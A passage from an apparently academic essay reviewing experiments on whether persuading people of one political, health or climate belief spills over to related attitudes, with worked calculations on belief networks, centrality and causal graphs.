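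The treatment may not have changed an attitude, so this result isn't proof that even strongly linked attitudes don't transmit change. People who read about religious employers were answering a different question. Someone who thinks a church should be free to choose its staff but a supermarket shouldn't will answer the two versions differently without having changed their mind. Coppock and Green hoped the wording would bring religious objections to mind and that people would keep them in mind for the later questions. The experiment shows only that this didn't happen.

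The replication was also less precise than its sample size suggests. If the employer question and the marriage ban correlated at 0.5, and the whole correlation were causal, the replication should have raised answers to the marriage question by about 0.2 points. The estimated rise was 0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.22, which includes both zero and 0.2.

The third experiment is better because it changed a belief by a large amount. It repeated a study by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White in which everyone saw a chart of American income inequality drawn from the same data. One group's chart had a vertical axis from 0 to 100, which made the line look almost flat. The other group's axis covered only the range of the data, so inequality seemed to rise steeply. Compared with the first chart, the second raised the share of people who believed that inequality had increased, by 26 percentage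 points in the original study and by 23 in the replication. The experiment also measured an attitude it did not target directly, system justification, which here means the view that the economic system is fair. One might expect people who learn that inequality has risen sharply to find the system less fair.

System justification fell by 0.18 SD in the original study (standard error 0.10) and by 0.07 SD in the replication (standard error 0.07). Coppock and Green describe these effects as small and close to zero. Neither is statistically significant alone, but both are in the predicted direction. Weighting the two by their precision gives a fall of 0.10 SD, with an interval from almost zero to 0.21. The treated belief moved by roughly half a standard deviation, so the spillover ratio would be about 0.2.

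That link is fairly strong, as strong as the one in the worked example of how change shrinks along a chain. It may also not exist, or the alarming chart may have affected views of fairness directly. But the combined result looks more like a weak effect that neither study was large enough to confirm than like evidence of no effect. Changing one belief by half a standard deviation is more than most persuasion achieves, and even that produced a barely detectable change in the second belief.

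These experiments share another weakness, which Coppock and Green acknowledge. The people who change their minds about the treated belief may be the ones whose beliefs are least connected. If someone's attitudes do depend on one another, they might resist the message and so contribute nothing to either effect. This is less of a concern with the inequality chart because it changed so many people's minds, though three quarters of participants didn't respond to it.

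Coppock and Green cite other field and survey experiments with the same pattern. Contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes about them without changing views on immigration policy. Treatments that altered trust in government did not change support for redistribution.

### Does it help to point out the connection?

People may fail to revise a second belief because they don't think of it. Coppock and Green tested a version of this with people who said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services and then asked for more spending on education. They pointed out this combination to a random half of them and asked that half about education again. Then everyone gave their views on spending in five other areas, such as Medicare and defence, which were combined on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to +1 (increase all five).

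Among people who preferred small government, those challenged in the survey wanted less spending across the five areas. Average support for spending among those who weren't challenged was 0.32 points in the first sample and 0.23 in the second. Among those who were, it was 0.17 and 0.15 points lower, a drop of more than half. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians come to hold such consistent views in the same way, because colleagues and commentators scold them whenever they stray.

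The challenge reminded people of a principle they had already endorsed rather than first changing a belief, so this isn't spillover in the usual sense. Some people may also have wanted to avoid being criticized again. Still, a chatbot can do the same thing. Someone who would never connect two opinions unaided might make them consistent once a conversation brings them up together. The drawback for an indirect persuader is that pointing out the connection also reveals where the argument is heading.

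Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, put the idea into a small model. A person with a treated belief at x and a related belief at y, both between 0 and 1, feels a discomfort of λ(x − y)². Removing it means searching memory for the related belief and revising it, at a cost of k. A cue that points out the connection multiplies this cost by some number c below 1. The person revises the related belief only if

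λ(x − y)² > c × k.

With λ = 1, a gap of 0.3 and a search cost of 0.2, the discomfort is 0.09 and the person does nothing. If a cue cuts the search cost to 0.08, which is less than the discomfort, the second belief moves all the way to the first. A gap of 0.5 would have the same effect without a cue, because it causes a discomfort of 0.25. In this model, spillover is zero until the change in the first belief passes a threshold, and then it is large, so an experiment with a modest message could miss a link that a more powerful one would reveal.

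Keskintürk then ran a preregistered experiment with 2,414 Americans. One group saw the inequality chart, and another saw an animation about how rarely poor children in the United States become rich. Two more groups saw the same materials followed by a sentence connecting the two issues, and a fifth group served as the control. The chart and the animation each produced large changes in beliefs about their own issue but no detectable change in beliefs about the other, even with the connecting sentence. The resulting preprint, *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, concludes that people may update their beliefs largely one domain at a time.

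The result on cues is weak evidence. With the cue, the estimates went in the predicted direction, but Keskintürk calls them "highly imprecise". If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 480 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.18 SD 80% of the time. If the inequality chart moved the belief it targeted by 0.5 SD, as it had before, the experiment would probably have missed any link weaker than 0.36 SD of change in a related belief per SD of change in the targeted one.

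The cues were also weak. One told readers that some experts think inequality "may be linked to differences in social mobility", but didn't explain how, or whether to expect more mobility or less. A persuader would surely say more. When shown their answers on both issues, most participants judged them consistent, and many of the others said the subject was complicated. If people don't feel a conflict between two beliefs, a cue can't lead them to resolve it.

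Keskintürk at first planned not to publish the study, and writes that nearly everyone who looks for dynamic constraint leaves null or mixed results unpublished. If so, the published record probably overstates how often a change in one belief spreads to others, though some of the unpublished studies may have been too small to detect it.

### A conversation on the doorstep

The best-known exception is *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), in which canvassers in Miami knocked on doors and talked to voters for about ten minutes. They asked people to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, then to consider how that experience might help them understand transgender people's lives. A comparison group talked about recycling. Among the 501 people who came to the door across both groups, those who talked about prejudice felt about ten points warmer towards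 transgender people on a 100-point scale than those in the comparison group. The difference lasted at least three months.

According to Coppock and Green, the conversations also changed opinions on gay rights, which would be spillover to a related topic. Hopkins and Mummolo list the same experiment among studies that found limited evidence of spillover. Both descriptions could be fair if the effect was real but confined to one closely related topic. Even then, the change in opinions about transgender people may not have caused the change in opinions on gay rights. The lesson about being judged for being different applies to gay people as readily as to transgender people, so a voter could have drawn both conclusions from the same memory.

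Three days and three weeks after the conversations, the two groups supported a local anti-discrimination law equally, despite feeling differently about the transgender people it protected. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so from the sixth week they added a definition to the question. The definition lowered support in the recycling group, whose members could now connect the law with people they disliked. This opened a gap of 0.36 points between the groups on a scale from −3 to +3.

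So an attitude that could influence an opinion can have no visible effect for weeks, because people don't realise that the two concern the same thing. A survey taken in the third week would have missed the link. But canvassers had also raised the law with voters, telling them that they might have to vote on it and showing them a video with arguments from both sides. The conversation could have changed views of the law directly, and the definition could then have led voters to express those views.

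### Which links carried change

Logic provides the clearest reason for one belief to follow another. William McGuire's students became more consistent just by answering a questionnaire. In 1960, he reported that when he also gave them messages supporting one premise of a syllogism, their belief in both the premise and the conclusion increased, although the messages didn't mention the conclusion. Belief in the conclusion increased by less than logic required.

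Part of the shortfall could come from how arguments combine. Let p be the probability that both premises are true, and q the probability that the conclusion is true even if the argument fails. Then

P(conclusion) = p + q × (1 − p).

Suppose a parent is 90% sure that any disease that can kill children is worth vaccinating against, and a message raises her belief that measles can kill from 50% to 80%. If the premises are independent, p rises from 0.45 to 0.72. With q at 0.4, her belief in vaccinating against measles rises from 67% to 83%, about half as much as her belief in the premise. With q at 0.8, it rises from 89% to 94%, less than a fifth as much. People usually have many grounds for their political opinions, so adding or removing one may change an opinion little even when they reason perfectly. McGuire allowed for these other grounds and still found that his students adjusted their beliefs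 too little.

Attitudes can also be linked by the similarity of their objects. Psychologists who study "lateral attitude change" present information about one object and measure attitudes to similar ones. *Determinants of Lateral Attitude Change* (Brannon, DeJong and Gawronski, 2019) reports three experiments with 982 people, in which changes spread to closely related objects but not to more distant ones. Neither people's certainty about their original attitude nor their moral conviction made a difference. *Targeting one Attitude to Change Another* (Linne, 2021) reports six experiments with 1,024 people, in which new attitudes to a product extended to similar products that the message hadn't mentioned. The effect was larger when the products were more similar.

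These results qualify the op-ed study by showing that attitudes can move together after a message about only one of them. But much of the effect may come from people applying a single judgment twice. For example, if a report that one brand of phone overheats makes people wary of a similar model, they have probably concluded something about the battery both phones share. Changing their view of the first phone in another way, such as by lowering its price, might not change their view of the second.

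Linne, Glaser and Bohner (2024) asked 124 students to grade an essay, told them that a professor had given it either a very good or a very poor grade, and let them grade it again. The students then graded a second essay by a different writer. The professor's grade shifted the students' grades by 0.48 SD for the first essay and 0.61 SD for the second. As with the crime argument, the untreated attitude moved at least as far as the treated one. Among the 65 students who didn't change their grade for the first essay, the second essay's grade still shifted by 0.73 SD.

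Linne and colleagues interpret this last result as displacement, in which people reject a message about its stated subject but accept it about a related one. Displacement would be useful to an indirect persuader, who wouldn't need to change the treated belief. But the students may instead have learned how generously professors mark. Those who kept their first grade, perhaps to avoid looking easily led, could still apply the new standard to an essay they hadn't yet graded. An older study of mock sentencing, on which the experiment was based, explained a similar result this way. The comparison also selects students by how they responded to the treatment, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

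Linne's 2021 experiments included a message from a right-wing populist source. Most participants rejected the message, yet it influenced their views on topics it hadn't mentioned more than their views on its own topic. Evidence for this pattern, called displacement, was weak overall across the six experiments, and Linne concluded that the evidence didn't support the theory of lateral attitude change in its current form.

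In that work, the most promising links for a persuader run from values to policies. When people changed their minds about equality, their views on several related policies changed too, and some results suggested that more change spread from a value than from a single policy. That makes sense because a value gives people a reason for each policy, while two policies may have little in common besides their supporters. The link from values to policies is also more like the one in the inequality experiments, where a belief about a fact should bear on a judgment of fairness, than the one in the op-ed experiments, where readers would have had to draw a general principle from one topic and apply it to another unprompted.

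Changing one attitude can also move a linked attitude in the opposite direction. In a study from *Lateral attitude change in social groups*, a dissertation, people read unfavourable descriptions of an invented group, the Laapians. Their evaluations of a second invented group, the Niffians, shifted the opposite way, apparently because people contrasted the two groups. The finding rests on a mediation analysis, so it is uncertain how the change spread from one attitude to the other. But if people often judge one group against another, a persuader could correctly identify two linked attitudes, change the first as intended, and push the second away from the goal.

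## Experiments that tested predictions from political attitude networks

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly used their own judgment to decide which beliefs ought to be connected. They can instead base their predictions on an estimated network. If its links carry influence, a message about one attitude should change nearby attitudes in the network more than distant ones, and researchers can record this prediction before anyone reads the message.

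### Predicting where a change will spread

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt tested predictions from political attitude networks in two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, after pilot studies with another 2,788. Participants first answered questions about their political attitudes. The researchers used these answers as each person's baseline and to estimate a single network for the whole sample. They then used the network to predict which attitudes would change after each message and by how much, and preregistered these predictions.

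In a later survey, researchers randomly assigned each person to a message about terrorism, a message about banking, or no message. A second experiment used the same design, with crime in place of terrorism. The messages changed the attitudes they addressed, and some other attitudes changed as well. Attitudes closer in the network to the one addressed typically changed more.

Distance in a network usually means the length of the shortest path, where each link has a length of 1 divided by its weight. Suppose views on terrorism have a link of 0.4 to views on military spending, which have a link of 0.4 to views on immigration, and views on terrorism have a link of 0.1 to views on abortion. The distances from terrorism are then 2.5 to military spending, 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 to immigration, and 10 to abortion. If the links were causal, raising the terrorism attitude by 1 SD would change the other three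 by 0.4, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and 0.1 SD, so closer attitudes would change more. This isn't always true. If the link to abortion were 0.19, views on abortion would be more distant than views on immigration (5.3 compared with 5) but would change more (0.19 SD compared with 0.16).

The spillover was small. Brandt told Grossmann that the changes in other attitudes were "not big" because they were secondary effects of messages that had only modest main effects. He added that, in simulations, changing one connected attitude doesn't necessarily change the rest, because the others hold each other in place. In the original write-up of *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, Keskintürk cited the study alongside Coppock and Green's as evidence that dynamic constraint is weak.

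It is surprising that the map worked at all, because Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt estimated it from one survey of many people. Brandt and Morgan's panel analysis suggests that such maps mostly record lasting differences between people. Either the map also contained some information about changes within a person, or something else made neighbouring attitudes change together.

### What network distance may be measuring

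The links may be causal. But attitudes that are close in a network also tend to be about similar things, so a message about one may contain arguments that apply to the other. For example, Hopkins and Mummolo's argument about crime moved views on terrorism spending at least as much as views on crime spending. Two questions may also be close because they measure almost the same attitude, in which case a change in both isn't spillover in any useful sense.

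These explanations predict different amounts of change. Suppose two attitudes, A and B, correlate at 0.49, and a message raises A by 0.20 SD.

| Why A and B correlate | Expected change in B |
|---|---|
| A influences B | 0.20 × 0.49 = 0.10 SD |
| B influences A | 0 |
| Party loyalty influences both | 0 |
| Both questions measure one attitude, with equal random error | 0.20 SD |

If the message also applies directly to B, almost any change in B is possible. The relationship with distance therefore counts against party loyalty alone having produced the correlations, unless the messages changed something as broad as party loyalty. It doesn't distinguish influence between attitudes from overlap in the messages or questions.

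Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also found that changes in the untreated attitudes were generally related to changes in the treated one, and they used a mediation analysis to attribute the spillover to that change. Measuring everyone beforehand makes this more convincing than the same analysis of a single survey, because lasting differences between people can't explain why two attitudes changed together. But the attitudes would also change together if the argument applied to both topics and some readers accepted it while others rejected it.

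A better test would use several arguments about terrorism that have little in common, such as one about civil liberties and one about cost. If the attitude to terrorism itself influences neighbouring attitudes in the network, the change in those attitudes should depend on how far it moves, regardless of which argument moved it. Independent readers could also rate how directly each argument applies to each question it didn't target. Researchers could then check whether distance in the network still predicts change among questions with the same rating.

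Researchers could also try to change the neighbouring attitude and measure the effect on the original one, because causal influence may differ by direction even though network distance doesn't. They could start by comparing the terrorism message's effect on views about crime with the crime message's effect on views about terrorism.

### Why Coppock and Green found almost nothing

Coppock and Green's op-ed experiments found almost no spillover, but they tested weaker links. Even among elites, questions on different topics correlated at only 0.22 on average, so few pairs of topics would have been closely linked on any map. Their experiment on religious objections involved strongly linked attitudes and also found little spillover, though it may not have changed an attitude.

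The statistical models also differ. Coppock and Green averaged the effects on all the untreated topics, whereas Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt tested whether the effects varied with distance. If a message moved two close neighbours by 0.06 SD each and left ten other attitudes unchanged, the average effect would be 0.01 SD, which is what Coppock and Green found among elites, but a model that includes distance could detect the pattern.

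Coppock and Green's data probably also contain a distance effect. They asked four questions about each op-ed's topic. On Mechanical Turk, answers to questions on the same topic correlated at about 0.30, so a network of all 16 questions would place each topic's four questions close together. If a researcher labelled one of the four questions on an op-ed's topic as the treated attitude and the other 15 as untreated, the nearest questions would show effects averaging about 0.42 SD and the more distant ones about 0.004 SD. Distance would predict change very well even if no change had spread from one attitude to another, because the op-ed was about all four questions.

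This shows that the two studies needn't conflict, though it doesn't prove that Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's result arose the same way. Coppock and Green expect two measures of the same attitude to move together, and more spillover between distinct attitudes when the message reaches both through the same intermediate beliefs. A gradual decline in spillover with distance would fit that view too.

Sample size explains less of the difference. Coppock and Green had 7,706 participants across three samples, but divided each sample among several op-eds. On Mechanical Turk they had about 600 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.16 SD on a single question 80% of the time. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt would have had about 1,000 per group if their groups were equal, which would lower the threshold to 0.13 SD, or to 0.09 SD after adjusting for baseline answers that correlate at 0.7 with the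 later ones. Averaging over many questions made Coppock and Green's overall estimate much more precise than an estimate for a single question, but also hid any small effects confined to a few neighbouring attitudes.

### A test with trust and social norms

Chambon, Dalege and colleagues (2022) compared messages about central and peripheral nodes among Dutch adults in *Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic*. They estimated a network from 6,093 people's answers in April and May 2020, then surveyed the same people up to four more times over about ten weeks. The network included trust in the authorities and health professionals, support for the COVID-19 rules, and the social norm, meaning how far people thought others followed the rules and cared about them.

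In the third survey, the researchers randomly assigned people to read messages meant to raise or lower either trust or the perceived social norm, or to read a control article about Netflix subscriptions. Each persuasive message combined two news headlines with invented results attributed to the study. The fifth survey used the same format for messages about support for the rules and the pandemic's economic consequences. The table compares the neighbours identified by the network's strongest links with those that differed between the "raise" and "lower" groups at the 1% significance level.

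| Subject of message | Strength centrality | Predicted neighbours (link weight) | Predicted neighbours that changed | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.83 | Support for rules (0.44), social norm (0.20), vaccination intention (0.17) | Support for rules, social norm | None |
| Social norm | 1.02 | Trust (0.20) | None | None |
| Support for rules | 2.05 | Trust (0.44), ease of rules (0.25), compliance (0.24) | None | Social norm |
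| Economic consequences | 1.09 | Worries about the rules (0.30) | Worries about the rules | Negative feelings |

Three of the eight predicted neighbours changed, and so did two other nodes that had no strong link predicting a change. This count may slightly understate how well the predictions did. After the message about support for the rules, the three predicted neighbours had p-values between 0.027 and 0.054, so some small effects may have just missed the significance threshold. The message about economic consequences did not significantly change the node it targeted (p = 0.015), so changes in the nodes around it are hard to interpret as spillover.

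The link between trust and the perceived social norm is the most informative because the researchers tested it in both directions. The trust messages changed the perceived norm, but the norm messages didn't change trust, even though they changed the perceived norm more than the trust messages changed trust. An undirected network would predict change in both directions. The result could mean that trust influences the perceived norm, or that the trust messages also affected the norm directly.

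Chambon and colleagues think it less likely that the trust messages affected the other two nodes directly, because they see no clear connection between the messages' content and those nodes. But news that makes the authorities look competent would also be a reason to support their rules. In the mediation analysis, the change in trust accounted for part of the spillover, but only for the message that raised trust. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis can't prove causation.

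A bigger problem is that, after random assignment, the researchers excluded people who failed a question about what the message had said. In the third survey, 96% of the control group passed, compared with about 70% of those told to expect high trust and 56% of those told that most people followed the rules. The researchers suspect that many in the last group failed because many news reports at the time said compliance was falling.

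If so, the people who passed may already have been more inclined to think that others complied. Excluding the rest could create a difference between groups even if the message persuaded nobody. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones would help rule this out.

Chambon and colleagues did not preregister their study. They advise modest expectations of interventions like these, and describe the network as resilient because so many nodes constrain one another. They suggest that future messages could first weaken the links that hold an attitude in place, or change large parts of the network at once. Either approach would be more ambitious than targeting a single well-placed belief.

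### Do central attitudes resist persuasion?

Theories of belief networks usually predict that central attitudes are harder to change. Cassario and Brandt give the example of someone who dislikes the Republican Party. If this attitude is central, coming to like the party would conflict with many of the person's other views. A more isolated attitude, perhaps the person's view of same-sex marriage, should be easier to change because the change would cause less conflict.

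Brandt and Vallabha tested whether central attitudes are harder to change than peripheral ones in three experiments, one with 890 American conservatives and two with 1,305 and 1,293 liberals. They used moral reframing, which argues for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. For example, a conservative might read that protecting forests is a patriotic duty. The messages were persuasive in 9 of 12 attempts, but central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones. This lack of difference held across all three experiments, all the attitudes tested, and different methods of mapping the belief system.

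The expected difference may have been too small to detect. In the Ising example about Barack Obama, making the links ten times stronger reduced the argument's effect on its own target by about a quarter. At that ratio, a message that moves a peripheral attitude by 0.20 SD would still move a central one by 0.15 SD, a gap of 0.05 SD. A rough calculation assumes that half the participants across the three experiments were treated, with one attitude per person and half of those attitudes central. Even if earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the experiments could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.11 SD or more. The results are therefore evidence against central attitudes being immovable, but those attitudes could still be modestly resistant.

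Cassario and Brandt also object that the experiments mapped only policy issues and left out attachments to political parties. Those attachments are the most central part of the network for most people, so the estimates of how centrality affects change may be inaccurate. Brandt told Grossmann that if a map omits partisanship, an issue can look central when it is only a proxy for partisanship.

The objection limits what the experiments show about party loyalty, but it explains less convincingly why they found no difference between issues. An issue that looks central because it stands in for party loyalty is strongly linked to something stable, so under the theory it should also be hard to change. A persuader is also more likely to choose between issues than to try to convert someone to another party.

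Cassario, Vallabha and Brandt returned to the question in *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change*, which they were due to present at a conference in April 2026. They first used simulations to work out what the theory implies, then mapped each participant's attitudes individually. In two experiments with 2,195 people in total, messages about central attitudes provoked more negative thoughts and feelings than messages about peripheral attitudes, and people rated their arguments as worse, but the two kinds of message were about equally persuasive.

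So people object more when a message challenges a central attitude, but they don't seem to change their minds less. This is hard to reconcile with the panel results, in which central attitudes were more stable over several weeks. Both findings could be right if the message changes the attitude at first and neighbouring attitudes gradually reverse the change.

Suppose a message moves a central attitude and a peripheral one by 0.30 SD each. Every week, the central attitude loses half of its remaining change as its neighbours pull it back, and the peripheral one loses a tenth. A survey immediately after the message would show no difference between the two changes. After four weeks, the central attitude would be 0.30 × 0.5⁴ = 0.02 SD from where it began, and the peripheral one 0.30 × 0.9⁴ = 0.20 SD.

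An experiment could test this by measuring both attitudes again some weeks later. The four-week study in which Cassario and Brandt found central attitudes more stable had a suitable design, because some participants received one of two experimental treatments in the second survey and the third survey followed two weeks later. Cassario and Brandt used only the control group.

### Choosing a target by centrality

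If central attitudes are as easy to change as peripheral ones, one argument against targeting them disappears. The proposed *cognitive structural approach to message design* (2026) would map a person's concepts and aim messages at the most central ones, which should have the largest effect on judgments and behaviour. It builds on studies from the 1970s that used the structure of voters' beliefs to suggest messages for political candidates. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also theorises that changing a central belief can cause a cascade of changes in other beliefs.

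Brandt and Vallabha's result gives these ideas less support than it might seem to. The theory assumes that connected attitudes influence each other, and from this it predicts both that central attitudes resist change and that changing them changes other attitudes. If central attitudes don't resist change, that is some reason to doubt the second prediction too. The experiments tested how easily the treated attitudes changed, and a central attitude could be easy to change because its links carry little influence.

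Even if every link were causal, centrality would be the wrong score for someone with a particular goal. Suppose a central belief has nine outgoing links of 0.1, one of them to the goal belief, and a peripheral belief has a single link of 0.3, also to the goal. A message that moves either belief by 0.20 SD produces the following changes:

| Treated belief | Total change in other beliefs | Change in goal belief |
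|---|---|---|
| Central | 9 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.18 SD | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 SD |
| Peripheral | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 SD | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 SD |

Shifting the central belief causes three times as much change overall, but only a third as much in the opinion the persuader wants to change. A campaign to shift a whole outlook might prefer to target the central belief, while a campaign to change a single opinion needs to know what that opinion depends on.

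*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) used language models to ask each participant about a deeply held attitude and a "focal belief" that the person considered central to it. The study then randomly assigned participants to a factual argument against the focal belief, an argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. In two large online samples, both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they addressed, and the effects lasted at least a week. Arguments against the focal belief changed the attitude more, and the change lasted longer.

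This approach is closer to what an indirect persuader needs than a ranking by centrality, because it starts from the attitude to be changed and looks for the beliefs behind it. The result also suggests that people have some insight into what their attitudes depend on. But an argument against the main reason someone gives for an attitude may also be a direct argument against the attitude, so some of the larger effect may not have passed through the focal belief. Participants had also just named that belief as their reason, so they could easily see which attitude the argument was meant to change.

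## Experiments that tested predictions about vaccine, food and climate beliefs

A belief about health or the climate often gives people a reason to hold another belief on the same topic. Thinking that measles can kill, for example, is a reason to vaccinate against it, whereas a view of banking gives someone little reason to hold any particular view of crime. If changing one belief does change another, the effect should be easier to detect with health and climate beliefs, and several teams have tried to predict it.

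### A map of fourteen vaccine beliefs

Powell and colleagues built their vaccination network from 14 scales. One measured people's intention to vaccinate their children, and the other 13 measured beliefs that might influence it. These ranged from broad beliefs, such as a preference for natural over artificial things, to specific ones, such as the claim that vaccines contain toxic additives. Each scale averaged people's agreement with several statements, which reduces random error. The final sample was 1,130 people in the United States.

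The researchers sorted the scales into four tiers (worldviews, theories, claims and intentions) and assumed that influence could run down the tiers but not up. They compared 14 versions of the search for a graph, half of them without this restriction. The version they chose starts by keeping the pairs of beliefs that have more than a 95% probability of being linked once the analysis accounts for the other beliefs. It then uses a score-based search called hill climbing to set the arrows. Some other versions fitted slightly better, but Powell and colleagues wanted a graph simple enough to guide message design.

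In the resulting graph, three beliefs have direct links to intention: how well vaccines work, how dangerous they are, and how severe childhood diseases are. The researchers had hoped to promote vaccination by teaching parents that an infant's immune system isn't easily overwhelmed, but beliefs about this hardly correlated with intention (−0.10). According to the graph, parents who think the immune system has a limited capacity worry more that vaccines strain it, which discourages vaccination, but they also think childhood diseases are more severe, which encourages it. These opposing effects could explain the weak correlation, and the lesson might weaken both worries and leave intention unchanged.

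This conclusion would help a campaign planner decide whether to pay for the lesson, but it depends on the direction of the arrow between beliefs about capacity and beliefs about severity. The tiers don't settle that direction, because both are specific claims. If thinking that diseases are severe leads parents to see infants as frail, rather than the reverse, the lesson would not make diseases seem milder, and it might work after all.

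### Whether the predictions needed arrows

Powell and colleagues had set aside 226 people to test the graph. They predicted each person's score on every scale from their other 13 scores. The correlation between predicted and real scores averaged 0.825 and ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 across scales.

That is impressive accuracy, but it isn't evidence for the arrows. In a linear model with every belief measured from its average, the best prediction of belief i is

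predicted xᵢ = −Σ (Kᵢⱼ / Kᵢᵢ) × xⱼ,

where K is the same inverse matrix that gives the partial correlations. The formula contains no directions. In the three-belief example, with trust in vaccine makers (A), belief in safety (B) and support for vaccinating children (C), the prediction for B is 0.4A + 0.4C. It correlates at 0.63 with the true answers under all three equivalent graphs, although they imply different effects of a message.

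Powell and colleagues relied on this property when they arbitrarily chose directions for three links that the data had left undirected. They assumed that the choice would not meaningfully affect the predictions. Imposing the tiers made little difference to the fit either. They considered this promising because it suggests that their theory doesn't conflict with the data, but it also means that the data gave little reason to prefer the theory. All 14 versions they compared were searches for directed graphs, but an ordinary regression of each belief on the other 13 would probably have predicted the held-out answers about as well.

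The tiers also fix the direction of the arrows that matter most to a persuader, those between beliefs and intention. Intention is in the bottom tier, so an arrow can run from a belief to intention but never back. The algorithm used by Bronstein and colleagues had no such rule, and it drew an arrow from willingness to vaccinate to belief in conspiracy theories.

Changing beliefs is a better test than predicting held-out answers. Powell, Weisman and Markman followed up with five survey studies of 3,196 people in total, published in 2023. Weisman and Gibson report in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents’ endorsement of COVID vaccines* that the later model explained how people revised their beliefs after educational messages and outside events. It also led to a new message that improved attitudes to vaccines. Beliefs about the danger of vaccines and the severity of disease were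 effective targets.

This is some of the best evidence that a belief map can help design a message. It leaves open whether the map's causal arrows helped, because a model without them can make many of the same predictions. Suppose that each SD of medical scepticism lowers belief in the severity of disease by 0.3 SD and directly lowers intention to vaccinate by 0.5 SD, and that each SD of belief in severity raises intention by 0.25 SD. Belief in severity then correlates with intention at 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.40. Suppose also that a message raises belief in severity by 0.30 SD.

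| Basis of the prediction | Intention | Medical scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| Directed graph | +0.075 SD | no change |
| Regression of intention on both beliefs | +0.075 SD | no prediction |
| Simple correlations | +0.12 SD | −0.09 SD |

The regression predicts intention correctly without learning any causal arrows, because it assumes that intention is the outcome. To test the arrow between scepticism and severity, researchers would have to check that scepticism stays the same after the message. Ruling out a fall in scepticism of 0.09 SD takes about 1,900 people per group, or 700 if answers before and after the message correlate at 0.8. The five studies had 3,196 people in total, so they could test few arrows this way.

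### What the disease message achieved without a map

Horne and colleagues had already found an effective message in 2015 by reasoning from expected utility, without estimating a network. One test of a new map is therefore whether it shows routes this reasoning would miss, such as the two opposing effects of beliefs about the immune system.

Their effect of 0.41 SD was measured against the spread of people's changes in attitude. It also looks smaller when measured against the spread of the attitudes themselves, which is wider. The disease message improved attitudes by about 0.18 points on a six-point scale compared with the control text, or roughly 0.17 SD of people's starting attitudes. That is close to the 0.14 SD average effect on intention that Parsons and colleagues found for risk messages.

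The gain was concentrated among the third of participants with the least favourable attitudes, whom a campaign would most want to persuade. Their attitudes improved by about 0.4 points. The most favourable third showed no gain, though many of them were already at or near the top of the scale. Horne and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the message, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gain lasted. Their five-item scale also combined the intention to vaccinate with a judgment about side effects, so it can't show which of the two changed. Powell and colleagues later treated them as separate nodes.

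The failure of the autism correction is only weak evidence against a causal link, because the interval around its effect on attitudes extends to about 0.13 SD. Even if the whole correlation of −0.70 were causal, reducing the autism belief by up to 0.19 SD would produce an effect within that interval.

There is also less reason now to worry that frightening messages strengthen the belief that vaccines cause autism. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that people who received a fear-based message believed in the link more strongly than people who received a visual correction, but the experiment had only about 120 participants. The Communication Initiative's *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* summarises a larger study that did not find this backfire effect. In that study, only the format that repeated each myth beside the facts reduced misconceptions.

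### The same method applied to COVID-19 vaccines

Weisman and Gibson applied the method to a December 2024 survey of 1,524 American parents, with roughly equal shares of Democrats, Republicans and others. Twelve scales measured the parents' beliefs, and the outcome was whether they would advise a friend to vaccinate a child against COVID-19.

The graph had 32 arrows, and its predictions for held-out parents had a correlation of 0.84 with their answers. Four beliefs had direct links to the outcome: that COVID-19 vaccines work, that they benefit the community, that they are dangerous for children, and general hesitancy about childhood vaccines. Weisman and Gibson then simulated messages that moved each belief by the same amount. They concluded that teaching parents about the vaccines' benefits, to the vaccinated child and to others, could be a powerful way to raise uptake. Beliefs about how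 severe COVID-19 is for children mattered little, unlike severity beliefs in the measles work.

The simulation depends on arrows that the data could not supply. The direction of six links was undetermined, so the researchers set it at random, and one of the six joins the two most promising targets, effectiveness and community benefits. Suppose each of these beliefs directly raises endorsement by 0.3 SD per SD, and the link between them has a strength of 0.5. If the arrow runs from effectiveness to community benefits, the total effects are

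effectiveness: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45
community benefits: 0.30.

Reversing the arrow swaps the two results, so a random choice of direction could determine which belief a campaign should target. Weisman and Gibson suspect that many parents don't clearly distinguish the two ideas. If so, there may not be two separate beliefs to target.

Endorsement may also overlap with these beliefs. It correlates at 0.85 with both, and at 0.91 after a correction for random error in the scales. Parents may be reporting one general opinion of COVID-19 vaccines in several ways. If so, a message that changed only their beliefs about hospital admissions would raise endorsement less than the graph predicts.

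Simulating equal changes in every belief also leaves out how hard each belief is to change. As the toy calculation about measles and vaccine safety showed, that difficulty can reverse the choice of campaign. Risk beliefs may be worth targeting if they change easily. *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback about immunity improved people's estimates of risk and increased their motivation to get vaccinated. Such feedback may also be a direct argument for vaccination, so the improved estimates may not explain all of the added motivation.

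### Maps made from people's own probabilities

Researchers can ask each person how likely one event would make another, instead of inferring links from correlations across people. Schotsch and Powell (2022), in *Understanding intuitive theories of climate change*, drew a graph in which greenhouse gas emissions influence global warming and ocean acidity, and warming influences sea levels, storms and droughts. They asked 400 Americans how likely each event was by 2040, and how likely it would be if its cause did or did not occur.

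If someone's answers fit together, then

P(warming) = P(warming | emissions cut) × P(emissions cut) + P(warming | no cut) × P(no cut).

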